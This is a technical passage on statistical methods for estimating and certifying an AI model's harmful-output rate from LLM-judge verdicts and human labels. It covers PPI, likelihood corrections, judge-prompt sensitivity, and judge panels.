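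Suppose people label 250 flagged and 250 unflagged responses, chosen at random within each group from a pool of 10,500. Sampling this way badly biased the Rogan-Gladen estimate, and unweighted PPI does little better, with an expected estimate of −16%. But the labels still give an unbiased estimate of the harmful share within each group, because selection depended only on the verdict. Weighting the two shares by the size of their groups gives 5%, with a standard error of 0.53 points, compared with 0.76 points for a labelled set chosen at random from the whole pool.

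The best allocation labels a share of each group proportional to the standard deviation of the label within that group. The standard deviation is 0.50 among flagged responses and 0.07 among unflagged ones, so a flagged response should be nearly seven times as likely to go to a labeller. Under this allocation, labellers receive 204 flagged and 296 unflagged responses, and the standard error is barely lower than with the even split.

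This design handles rare misses poorly. Only about one in 180 unflagged responses is harmful, so a quarter of samples of 250 unflagged responses will contain no misses. The estimate then omits misses altogether, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.32 points. But the true share of misses in the unflagged group could be as high as 1.2%, which would add about 1.1 points to the harmful rate.

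Evaluators can also divide responses by something other than the verdict, such as hazard category, and fit a separate coefficient in each group. This method, called stratified PPI, can give the verdicts a large weight in groups where the judge is reliable and almost none in the others. The limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still applies within each group. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, adding judge verdicts to a stratified sample rarely reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half when the tested models were among the strongest.

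*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested using the judge's confidence to decide what people should label. It used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four candidate answers each, scored by GPT-5 from 0 to 100. Confidence was the margin between the two highest scores. The quantity to estimate was how much better the judge's top-scored answers were than randomly picked ones, as a share of the best possible improvement.

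Labelling low-margin prompts first gave an estimate with 1.2 times the variance of random labelling when a quarter of the prompts had labels, and twice the variance when half did. An ideal allocation would have cut the variance by 45% and 77% respectively, but Landesberg could compute it only because all the reference scores were already known.

The margin failed because it predicted the uncertainty in the labels poorly. Its correlation with whether the judge picked the right answer was only 0.06. Its correlation with the spread of the reference scores was 0.16 but should have been negative, since labelling low-margin prompts helps only if their scores are more spread out. The margin hardly varied because the judge used only about 20 different scores and the top two answers tied on about 99% of prompts.

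Asking the judge for a 95% interval, or scoring each answer five times, gave a better signal. Both measures correlated at 0.26 with the benefit of consulting the reference scores. But the benefit was in picking the best answer to a prompt, not in estimating an average, and none of these experiments involved harmful output.

The same mistake is possible with harm verdicts. The judge in the running example is least certain about the borderline responses (g = 0.59), which are all harmless. Their labels would never vary, so having people label mostly those responses would waste nearly all of the labelling effort. If people labelled nothing else, the labelled set would contain no harmful responses, and no weighting could repair the estimate. A pilot that labels randomly chosen responses in every score range can show where the labels vary, and a minimum selection probability for every response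 keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

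## When the judge's error rates are only roughly known

An evaluator with few or no human labels may still know roughly how often the judge errs. For example, an earlier test on similar prompts might have put its false positive rate between 3% and 7%. Such information can replace many labels if it is correct, but it can badly bias the estimate if it is wrong.

### Bounds without any human labels

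Suppose the evaluator has only the 10,000 verdicts and knows that the judge's false positive rate f is between 3% and 7% and its sensitivity s is between 85% and 95%. The Rogan-Gladen formula, θ = (p − f)/(s − f), converts the judged rate p of 9.25% into a true rate θ that depends on f and s. Raising either f or s lowers θ here, so θ is highest when both are at the bottom of their ranges and lowest when both are at the top.

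| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 85% | 7.6% |
| 3% | 95% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.0% |
| 7% | 85% | 2.9% |
| 7% | 95% | 2.6% |

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 2.6% to 7.6%, and collecting more verdicts cannot narrow that range. Sampling noise adds comparatively little uncertainty, since allowing for the 95% interval around the judged rate widens the range only to between 1.9% and 8.3%.

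Nearly all of the width of the range for θ comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, f. If the evaluator knew that f was exactly 5% but had only a range for the sensitivity, θ would be between 4.7% and 5.3%. If the evaluator knew the sensitivity but had only a range for f, θ could be anywhere from 2.7% to 7.2%.

An upper limit on θ doesn't require knowing f. The judge flags at least θ × s of all responses as harmful, so θ can't exceed p/s. If sensitivity is at least 85%, the limit is 10.9%. A lower limit above zero does require knowledge of f, because a false positive rate of 9.25% would account for every flag even if no responses were harmful.

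### Adding a few labels through the likelihood

With only bounds on the judge's error rates, every value inside them is equally possible. Human labels make some values more plausible than others, and maximum likelihood combines the labels, the judge's verdicts and any bounds in one calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for evaluations with a small human-labelled set and a large judge-only set.

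The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for given values of θ, s and f. The human-labelled sample from the previous section contained 28 harmful responses and 52 flagged ones. Suppose the judge flagged 25 of the 28 harmful responses.

| Kind of response | Count | Probability of one such response |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful, flagged | 25 | θ × s |
| Labelled harmful, not flagged | 3 | θ × (1 − s) |
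| Labelled harmless, flagged | 27 | (1 − θ) × f |
| Labelled harmless, not flagged | 445 | (1 − θ) × (1 − f) |
| Judge only, flagged | 925 | θ × s + (1 − θ) × f |
| Judge only, not flagged | 9,075 | 1 − θ × s − (1 − θ) × f |

The log-likelihood is the sum, over the six rows, of each row's count times the logarithm of its probability. The estimates are the values of θ, s and f that maximize it.

The labels alone give estimates of θ = 5.6%, s = 89.3% and f = 5.7%. Together these imply a judged rate of 10.4%, which fits poorly with the 9.25% in the judge-only set. Maximizing the full likelihood changes the estimates to θ = 5.1%, s = 88.0% and f = 5.1%. This is unconstrained maximum likelihood, since it puts no limits on the error rates. Here it gives almost the same answer as PPI++.

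Constrained maximum likelihood maximizes the likelihood over only the values of s and f that the evaluator considers possible. The limits could be as wide as the ranges above or as narrow as a single value for each rate. Shen and colleagues prove their theorems for single values because ranges are much harder to analyze.

### If the error rates are exactly right

Fixing s and f at their true values leaves θ as the only unknown. In large samples, the constrained estimate is then a weighted average of the harmful share of the 500 human labels, which has a standard error of 0.97 percentage points, and the judged rate corrected with the known error rates, which has a standard error of 0.34 points. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the labels 11% of the weight and the corrected rate 89%.

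For m human labels, n judge-only verdicts and a correlation of ρ between label and verdict, Shen and colleagues derive these large-sample variances:

known error rates: θ(1 − θ)/m × 1/(1 + ρ² × n/m)

unconstrained: θ(1 − θ)/m × (1 − ρ² × n/(n + m))

With ρ² = 0.41, the standard error is 0.32 points if the judge's error rates are known and 0.76 points if they are not. Knowing them therefore reduces the standard error as much as collecting 5.6 times as many labels and verdicts would. Adding only verdicts would keep reducing the first standard error toward zero but would barely change the second.

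### How wrong an assumed error rate can be

If the assumed values are wrong, the estimate has a bias that never goes away, however much data of both kinds the evaluator collects in the same proportion. For small mistakes, the result of Shen and colleagues amounts to

bias ≈ −weight × [(1 − θ) × mistake in f + θ × mistake in s] / J

where each mistake is the assumed value minus the true one, J is s − f, and the weight is the 89% given to the corrected rate. Assuming a false positive rate of 4% when it is really 5% adds about 1 percentage point to the estimated harmful rate. Assuming a sensitivity of 89% when it is really 90% adds about 0.05 points.

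The false positive rate matters more than the sensitivity because, as in the Rogan-Gladen estimator, it applies to the 95% of responses that are harmless, while the sensitivity applies only to the 5% that are harmful. The ratio of their effects is (1 − θ)/θ, which is 19 in the example and would be 99 at a true rate of 1%. Setting f one point too high would roughly offset setting s nineteen points too low, so the estimate of θ can be plausible even when the assumed error rates are wrong.

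In the example, the unconstrained likelihood estimate has a variance of 0.58 squared percentage points, and fixing the error rates reduces it to 0.10. Fixing them therefore lowers the mean squared error as long as the squared bias is below 0.48, which means a bias of less than 0.69 points. To stay within that limit, the assumed false positive rate has to be within about 0.7 points of the truth, whereas the sensitivity can be off by more than 10 points.

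Unconstrained maximum likelihood estimates the false positive rate f along with θ from the same data, and its standard error for f, 0.70 points, closely matches this tolerance. Fixing f at a value from outside the data is therefore worthwhile only if that value is more accurate than this estimate. Reaching that accuracy with labels from another evaluation would require about 1,000 harmless responses, and the judge would need the same false positive rate in both evaluations.

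As the evaluation grows, the variance shrinks but the bias doesn't, so any wrong value eventually adds more error than it removes. Shen and colleagues calculate that this starts at the sample size where the variance advantage equals the squared bias. The next table applies their formula to the example, with 20 judge-only responses per human label and assuming the correct sensitivity.

| Mistake in the assumed false positive rate | Bias in the harmful rate | Human labels at which the advantage reverses | Judge-only responses at that point |
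|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 960 | 19,200 |
| 1 point | 1 point | 240 | 4,800 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 60 | 1,200 |

With 500 labels, using an assumed rate helps if it is off by half a point, but leaving f free is better if it is off by a full point. The last row is only a rough guide because the formulas assume large samples, and 60 random labels contain about three harmful responses.

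At lower harmful rates the tolerance is smaller. If the true rate were 1% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the assumed false positive rate would have to be right to within about 0.4 percentage points.

### Intervals built from the same labels

Because assuming a single value for each error rate is so risky, the practical version of the method uses an interval instead. Shen and colleagues compute each interval from the human-labelled set. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible error rate as equally likely, update it with the labels, and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. This 75% credible interval narrows as the number of labels grows.

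In the sample above, the interval is about 4.7% to 7.2% for the false positive rate and about 79% to 93% for the sensitivity. The unconstrained estimates of 5.1% and 88.0% are inside these intervals, so the constraints change nothing. For the running example, a rough calculation suggests that the interval for f would affect the estimate in about one sample in eight.

A basic weakness of this approach is that the intervals add no information about the judge beyond what the labels already contribute to the likelihood. Unconstrained maximum likelihood uses those labels efficiently in large samples, so intervals computed from the same labels can't improve on it there. Any gain has to come from small samples, where the uniform prior moves extreme estimates toward the middle.

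A simulation by Shen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. It used 10,000 verdicts, a true rate of 50%, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. The table compares their published mean squared errors with approximate mean squared errors for the exact unconstrained maximum, derived from the same settings.

| Human labels | Constrained, as published | Unconstrained, derived |
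|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0034 | 0.0038 |
| 50 | 0.00183 | 0.00185 |
| 100 | 0.00096 | 0.00093 |

The gain is about 10% with 25 labels. With 50 and 100 labels, the differences are smaller than the simulation's own noise.

The interval from a uniform prior can also exclude the true value. If a random sample contains no harmful responses, the 75% interval for the sensitivity runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the judge's true sensitivity of 90% in the example. This matters little when harm is rare, because the sensitivity then has little effect on the estimate. But even with plenty of labels, a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time.

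The theorems apply to fixed values chosen in advance, so they don't cover this version of the method. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out intervals estimated from labels also used in the likelihood. The evidence for the intervals is therefore experimental.

*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, took the limits from known bounds on the judge's performance. Bounds from outside the evaluation add information, but they have to be narrow to affect the estimate. In the running example, unconstrained likelihood already estimates f to within about 1.4 points in 95% of samples, so the range of 3% to 7% would almost never change the result.

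### Experiments with and without strata

Like stratified PPI, the stratified version of the method divides the responses into groups, or strata. It estimates a harmful rate, a sensitivity and a false positive rate in each group, then averages the harmful rates, weighted by group size. Shen and colleagues sort responses by the judge's confidence in its verdict and split them into three equal groups. They label more responses in groups where the judge's probabilities suggest that the labels will vary more.

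In the running example, sorting responses by how close g is to 0 or 1 would put all the harmful and borderline responses in the least confident third, leaving only plainly harmless ones in the other two. Dividing the 500 labels equally among the three groups would lower the standard error from 0.76 to 0.71 points, even with no limits on the error rates. Their allocation rule would send about 300 labels to the least confident group and lower the standard error to 0.53 points. Much of the benefit of strata can therefore come from how the labels are allocated. Real confidence scores won't separate the responses this neatly.

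The main experiment on harmful output estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. It used SafeRLHF, a set of model responses with human safety labels, and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge. A second experiment estimated how often Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct made errors when classifying online comments as toxic or not. It used the Jigsaw collection of comments, which has human toxicity labels, and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge of the classifier's answers. Each experiment drew 1,000 random samples and compared the estimates with the rate in the full dataset.

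| Experiment | Reduction in mean squared error, no strata | Reduction with strata |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | about 9% | over 30% |
| Jigsaw | up to about 9% | up to about 23% |

The baselines included PPI++, its stratified version, unconstrained likelihood and the efficient estimator from Chen and colleagues. These gains are for few labels and shrink as labels are added. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more. When Shen and colleagues divided the labels equally among the strata, the gain on SafeRLHF remained clear, but the methods performed much more similarly on Jigsaw.

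Stratifying leaves fewer labels in each group, so the uniform prior has more influence on the intervals. This may partly explain why constraints help more with strata than without them.

The results for rare failures are much worse. In another simulation, the true rate was 1%, and the judge had 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, constrained likelihood had a root mean squared error of 7.7 percentage points, while the human labels alone would have had a standard error of 1.0 points. With 25 labels, the errors were 12.1 points for constrained likelihood and 2.0 for the labels alone. At a true rate of 2% with 100 labels, constrained likelihood improved on the labels alone, with an error of 1.2 points compared with 1.4.

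The likelihood itself probably doesn't cause errors that large, because its maximum should stay fairly close to what the labels show. A few runs in which the numerical search ended far from the maximum could explain them. With 25 labels, errors of this size would occur if 1.5% of runs returned a rate near 100%. Shen and colleagues report no failed runs. They also prove that the problem can be rewritten so that every local maximum is a global one. An evaluator working with rare harm should use that form with a standard solver and check the answer against the human labels.

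### Certifying that harm is below a limit

Sometimes the evaluator needs a decision more than an estimate, such as when a developer has to show that a model's harmful-output rate is below 8% before releasing it. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the judge's verdicts into a statistical test for this purpose. The test assumes that the true rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption.

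The first step translates the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judged rate. If the limit is L, a model exactly at it would have a judged rate of

f + (s − f) × L

For the running example's judge and a limit of 8%, this comes to 11.8%. The evaluator estimates s and f from the human-labelled set, then subtracts a safety margin:

threshold = f + (s − f) × L − 1.645 × √[q(1 − q)/n + L² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/m₀]

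Here q is the translated limit, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless labelled responses. The model passes if its judged rate is below the threshold. The factor 1.645 sets a 5% chance of false certification, which means passing a model whose true rate is at or above the limit.

The last two terms under the root allow for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and without them the test would be far too lenient. With 500 labels, the full margin in the example is 1.8 percentage points, so the threshold is 10.0%. A margin that covered only the noise in the 10,000 verdicts would be 0.5 points. The test would then pass a model with a true rate of exactly 8% about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

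Feng and colleagues' theorem bounds the chance of false certification by 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the remainder, so it is weaker than the finite-sample control they describe. With 25 harmful labels, the theorem alone can't rule out a chance well above 5%, though the rate stayed close to 5% in their experiments. They warn that the normal approximation behind the test can be inaccurate when labels are very few or failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial intervals for such cases.

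Their examples show how much the judge's estimated error rates can vary when the labelled set is small. They used one classifier and one judge on a set of offensive tweets, and drew several sets of 25 labels. In four of these sets, chosen to illustrate disagreements between tests, the estimated false positive rate was 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%. The 53% estimate raised the translated limit to 67%. The judged rate of 45% was below that limit, so the test certified the classifier, although its true error rate was 41% and the actual limit was 30%.

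In a certification test, overestimating the judge's false positive rate is the dangerous mistake because some flags on harmful outputs then count as false positives, whereas underestimating it makes the test stricter.

### The power the test loses

The other mistake is failing to certify a model that meets the limit. The power of a test is its chance of certifying such a model. The next table shows the approximate power when the true rate is 5%, as in the example, and the limit is 8%, with all thresholds set for a 5% chance of false certification.

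| Test | Chance of passing the model |
|---|---|
| Judge's error rates known exactly | nearly 100% |
| PPI++ | 98% |
| 500 human labels only | 85% |
| *Noisy but Valid* | 76% |

Like the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the test loses precision because it doesn't use how many of the labelled responses are harmful. Even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would raise its power to only 79%.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test has more power than one based on human labels alone, for large samples and a large judge-only set:

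J² > [L² × s(1 − s)/θ + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)]

In the example, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.13, so the human labels are the better choice. With the same sensitivity, the result would reverse only if the judge's false positive rate were below about 2.8%.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on the Jigsaw comments, the offensive tweets and SafeRLHF, with 1,000 random repetitions per setting. It clearly outperformed the human labels alone when the judge was reliable, but did worse than them with weaker judges. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their method, and none matched a test with known error rates. Feng and colleagues accept lower power because their method explicitly estimates the judge's errors, which helps an evaluator choose between judges. But an evaluator can calculate the same error rates from the same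 labels and still use PPI++ for the decision, so accepting lower power seems unnecessary.

As with PPI, an evaluator who used some labels to choose the judge needs new labels for the test. Otherwise, the chance of false certification can rise above 5%.

### Bounds in a certification test

Feng and colleagues try to recover some of the lost power by limiting the estimated error rates to a range the evaluator considers plausible. They move any estimate outside the range to the nearest endpoint. The loosest version assumes only that the judge's sensitivity is at least 50% and its false positive rate is at most 50%. The tightest keeps each estimate within a relative 1% of its true value. The limits increased power, most of all with fewer than 50 labels.

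The tight limits show how much it would help to know the judge's error rates accurately, but an evaluator would seldom know them that well. Even the widest of these limits, within 5% of the true value, requires knowing the running example's false positive rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. Measuring it with a standard error that small would take about 7,600 labels of harmless outputs.

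Feng and colleagues warn that wrong limits can make the test invalid, and in the example a small mistake is enough. Suppose the evaluator has the correct sensitivity but treats the false positive rate as known to be 6% when it is really 5%. The translated limit rises from 11.8% to 12.7%. If the margin accounts only for noise in the verdicts, the test would then pass a model with a true rate of exactly 8% about 88% of the time.

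An evaluator who trusts the bounds but not any particular value within them can use the worst case. For certification, the worst case is the lowest plausible false positive rate and sensitivity. With the ranges from the start of this section, these are 3% and 85%, so the 8% limit corresponds to a judged rate of 9.6%. Subtracting 0.5 percentage points for noise in the verdicts gives a threshold of 9.1%.

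This test needs no human labels, and its chance of false certification stays near 5% as long as the true error rates are within the bounds. It would pass the example model only about 27% of the time, because the model's expected judged rate of 9.25% is just above the threshold. Narrowing the range for the false positive rate to 4–6% would raise the threshold to 10.0% and the chance of passing to more than 99%.

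## When judge errors differ between models, attacks and judge prompts

The corrections so far assume that the labels or error rates describe how the judge behaves on the tested responses. Evaluators often reuse these labels or rates for a new model, a new attack or a reworded judge prompt, where the judge may make different mistakes.

In an earlier example, two models had the same true rate of 5%, but the second wrote more borderline responses. The judge's false positive rate was therefore 8% on the second model and 5% on the first, and the judged rates were 12.1% and 9.25%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 8.35% for the second model and 5% for the first. With 10,000 verdicts per model and 500 labels from the first, the 3.35-point difference has a standard error of about 0.57 points, so the evaluator would report a gap of nearly six standard errors between two equally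 safe models.

### Judges compared with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how well judges grade responses to jailbreak attempts. It used 100 HarmBench requests, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five ways of eliciting harmful responses. These ranged from asking directly many times to automated searches, some of which use a judge's scores to choose what to try next. People rated responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The ratings measure compliance, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

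The figure of 6,642 labels in the paper's abstract is correct, not the 6,442 in its introduction, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. The paper also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless responses. People rated 1,437 responses (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless.

A judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark had flagged all of these responses, but by the human labels nearly four in five of its flags were false. The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, chosen so that half were harmful, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack, so changing its threshold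 for "harmful" would have helped little.

These accuracies are lower than the same judges would achieve on a random sample, because the set contains no plain refusals and every harmless response in it had already been wrongly flagged by one judge. In the running example, if the judge regraded the harmless responses it had flagged once, its false positive rate on them would be 37% instead of 5%. The audit's figures therefore can't be used as error rates in a correction formula, but they are still good evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on the combination of tested model and attack.

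Safety researchers usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the responses. One of the five methods made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to produce a false positive. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. That adjustment removes false positives but doesn't account for harmful responses the judge missed, so in the running example it would turn 9.25% into 4.5%, slightly below the true 5%. Because people labelled only flagged responses, the audit can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT's judge missed.

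The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before concluding that an attack worked. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flags include at least one harmful response 92% of the time. If the judge misreads every response to a particular request, ten flags are no better than one. Accuracy did differ greatly between requests, and keeping only the 41 easiest raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain comes from choosing the requests and measuring accuracy on the same data, and a test limited to those requests would estimate a different harmful rate.

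### Twelve wordings of the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* kept the responses and the judge model fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each gave one response to each of the 400 HarmBench requests, and Claude Sonnet 4-6 graded every response under 12 prompts. All the prompts used the same definition of harm. They told the judge to assess a response either claim by claim or as a whole, with or without an expert persona, and each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

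| Tested model | Lowest judged rate | Highest judged rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The usual 95% interval for DeepSeek V3 would run from about 10% to 17% under one judge prompt and from 33% to 42% under another. The responses were identical, so response sampling can't explain the gap. Rewording the judge prompt without changing the persona or grading method moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

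GLM-5 had a higher judged rate than Claude Sonnet under some judge prompts and a lower one under others. Such a reversal appeared in 84% of the datasets created by resampling the requests. If the judge had the same error rates on every model, a higher true rate would always mean a higher judged rate, and changing the judge prompt could reorder the models only through noise. The reversals therefore suggest that the judge's error rates differ between models under at least some prompts.

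The size of the effect depends on the kind of harm. The judged rate on the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the judge prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which is large compared with their average rate of 5.5%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt gives a rate closest to the true one.

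### Why the interval narrows around the wrong value

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* decomposes variance to separate the ways judges differ. In its AILuminate data, three judges repeatedly graded 141 responses from four models, using five prompt wordings. The judge-related 73% of the variance has three parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
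|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| A wording affects some judges more than others | 12.4% |

With only three judges these shares are rough, though the total stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge was left out. The effect of wording averaged over the judges was below 0.5%. A wording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient has little average effect, and its influence appears in the last row of the table. This result is compatible with the swings of up to 24 points for DeepSeek, because that experiment used a single judge and different wordings.

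An ordinary confidence interval reflects only how much the verdicts vary around their own average. Collecting more responses therefore narrows the interval but doesn't correct the shift in the estimated rate caused by a strict judge or judge prompt.

Suppose that in the running example, reasonable judge prompts give judged rates that average 9.25%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between prompts. An evaluator picks one of these prompts at random and computes the usual interval.

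| Responses | Reported standard error | Actual standard error | Chance that the 95% interval contains 9.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.0 points | 22% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 points | 2.0 points | 7% |

The same study found this pattern in Chatbot Arena data. Intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for differences between judges and prompts kept coverage at or above 95%. However, the target was the average over three judges and five prompts, so a wider interval of this kind would cover 9.25% in the example and could still exclude the true 5%.

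Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error on AILuminate by 49% but required nine times as many judge calls. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions with the same three judges reduced it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many calls as one judge with one prompt.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model would save money on human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this approach on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong, and the benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels.

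On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates of that difference, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
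| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts rank the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction makes the error about 2.2 times as large for Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large for Gemma 4 31B. With shared error rates, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. On Qwen's answers, J was 0.38 for Mistral Large and 0.53 for Gemma 4 31B, and dividing by those values reproduces the figures in the second row. Because J is positive, dividing by it can't change the sign of the difference, so this correction can only make a wrong ranking look more decisive. On Gemma 3's answers, J was only 0.09 and 0.18. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident wrong ranking but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

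PPI++ estimated the direction of the gap correctly but overestimated its size. This is surprising because the method is nearly unbiased when the labelled questions are chosen at random. An unlucky split between labelled and test questions could explain the overestimate. Fiedler concludes that every estimate should be doubted when the judge is this poor.

Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing error rates, and treating a clear difference as a warning. Sharing error rates can still mislead when J is similar. On the maths questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

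One reason is that J stays the same if the sensitivity and the false positive rate rise by the same amount. Suppose the judge in the running example flags the second model's responses more readily, with a sensitivity of 93% and a false positive rate of 8%. J is 0.85 for both models, yet the shared correction gives the second model a rate of 8.5% instead of the true 5%. Comparing the false positive rates directly would be a better check when harm is rare, but detecting a rise from 5% to 8% with 80% probability takes about 1,050 labelled harmless responses from each model.

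An evaluator with labels from both models doesn't need to share error rates between them. With 500 random labels per model, separate PPI++ estimates would give an unbiased difference with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The shared correction has half that standard error but is off by 3.35 points.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Many evaluators average the verdicts of several judge models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel. How far they cancel depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If each of K judges has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

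σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

Independent judges would give σ²/K, so the panel is worth

effective number of judges = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

As K grows, this rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) points out that with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, a panel gains little after the second or third judge.

Measured correlations are in or near that range. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 on a text-classification task, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.5. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones on its main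 data and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A significance test that counts every vote as a separate observation therefore overstates the evidence, even when the judges are unanimous.

These figures describe votes on individual responses. In a harmful-output rate estimated from thousands of responses, mistakes that are independent across responses average out even with a single judge. Each judge's offset, the gap between its judged rate and the true rate, remains. A panel averages out only the part of the offset that is specific to each judge, not the part common to all of them.

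Suppose judges' offsets average 4.25 points, as in the running example, with a standard deviation of 2 points between judges. Ignoring sampling noise, one randomly chosen judge has a root mean squared error of 4.70 points. Averaging five judges reduces the error to 4.34 points, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 4.25. As judges were added, agreement within the panel would improve and the average would settle at 9.25%.

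Safety judges share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimously wrong on several requests. When three judges all misjudged a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety judges on 37,660 responses to Chinese requests, most of which were disguised in one of 21 ways. Two disguises lowered the sensitivity of all seven judges. Other models produced most of the reference labels, and experts checked samples of them, so the study could have missed errors that those models share with the judges.

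Panels can still improve accuracy when the judges' mistakes differ enough. On Chatbot Arena, averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers separately, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

### Rotating the judges

Running a whole panel on every response multiplies the cost. *CyclicJudge* avoids this by assigning the judges in rotation, so that each grades an equal share of the responses. Write G for the variance between responses to the same prompt, D for the variance of the judges' offsets, and E for the remaining noise. With n prompts and b judge calls per prompt, the variance that remains after leaving out differences between prompts is:

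| Assignment of K judges | Variance |
|---|---|
| Every judge grades every response | (K × G + E)/(nb) |
| One random judge per response | (G + D + E)/(nb) |
| Judges in rotation | (G + E)/(nb) |

Having every judge grade each response cancels the differences between their offsets, but the same budget then covers fewer responses. Assigning one judge at random to each response covers more responses but may use strict judges more often than lenient ones. Rotating through the judges covers as many responses as random assignment and uses each judge equally often.

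The researchers tested this with five judges and three models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench. They report that, at five calls per question, rotation cut the variance by 30% to 35% compared with random assignment. These figures exclude the variance between questions, which neither method changes. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the published variance components imply a reduction of 35% for the fixed set of questions but only 9% when generalizing to new ones.

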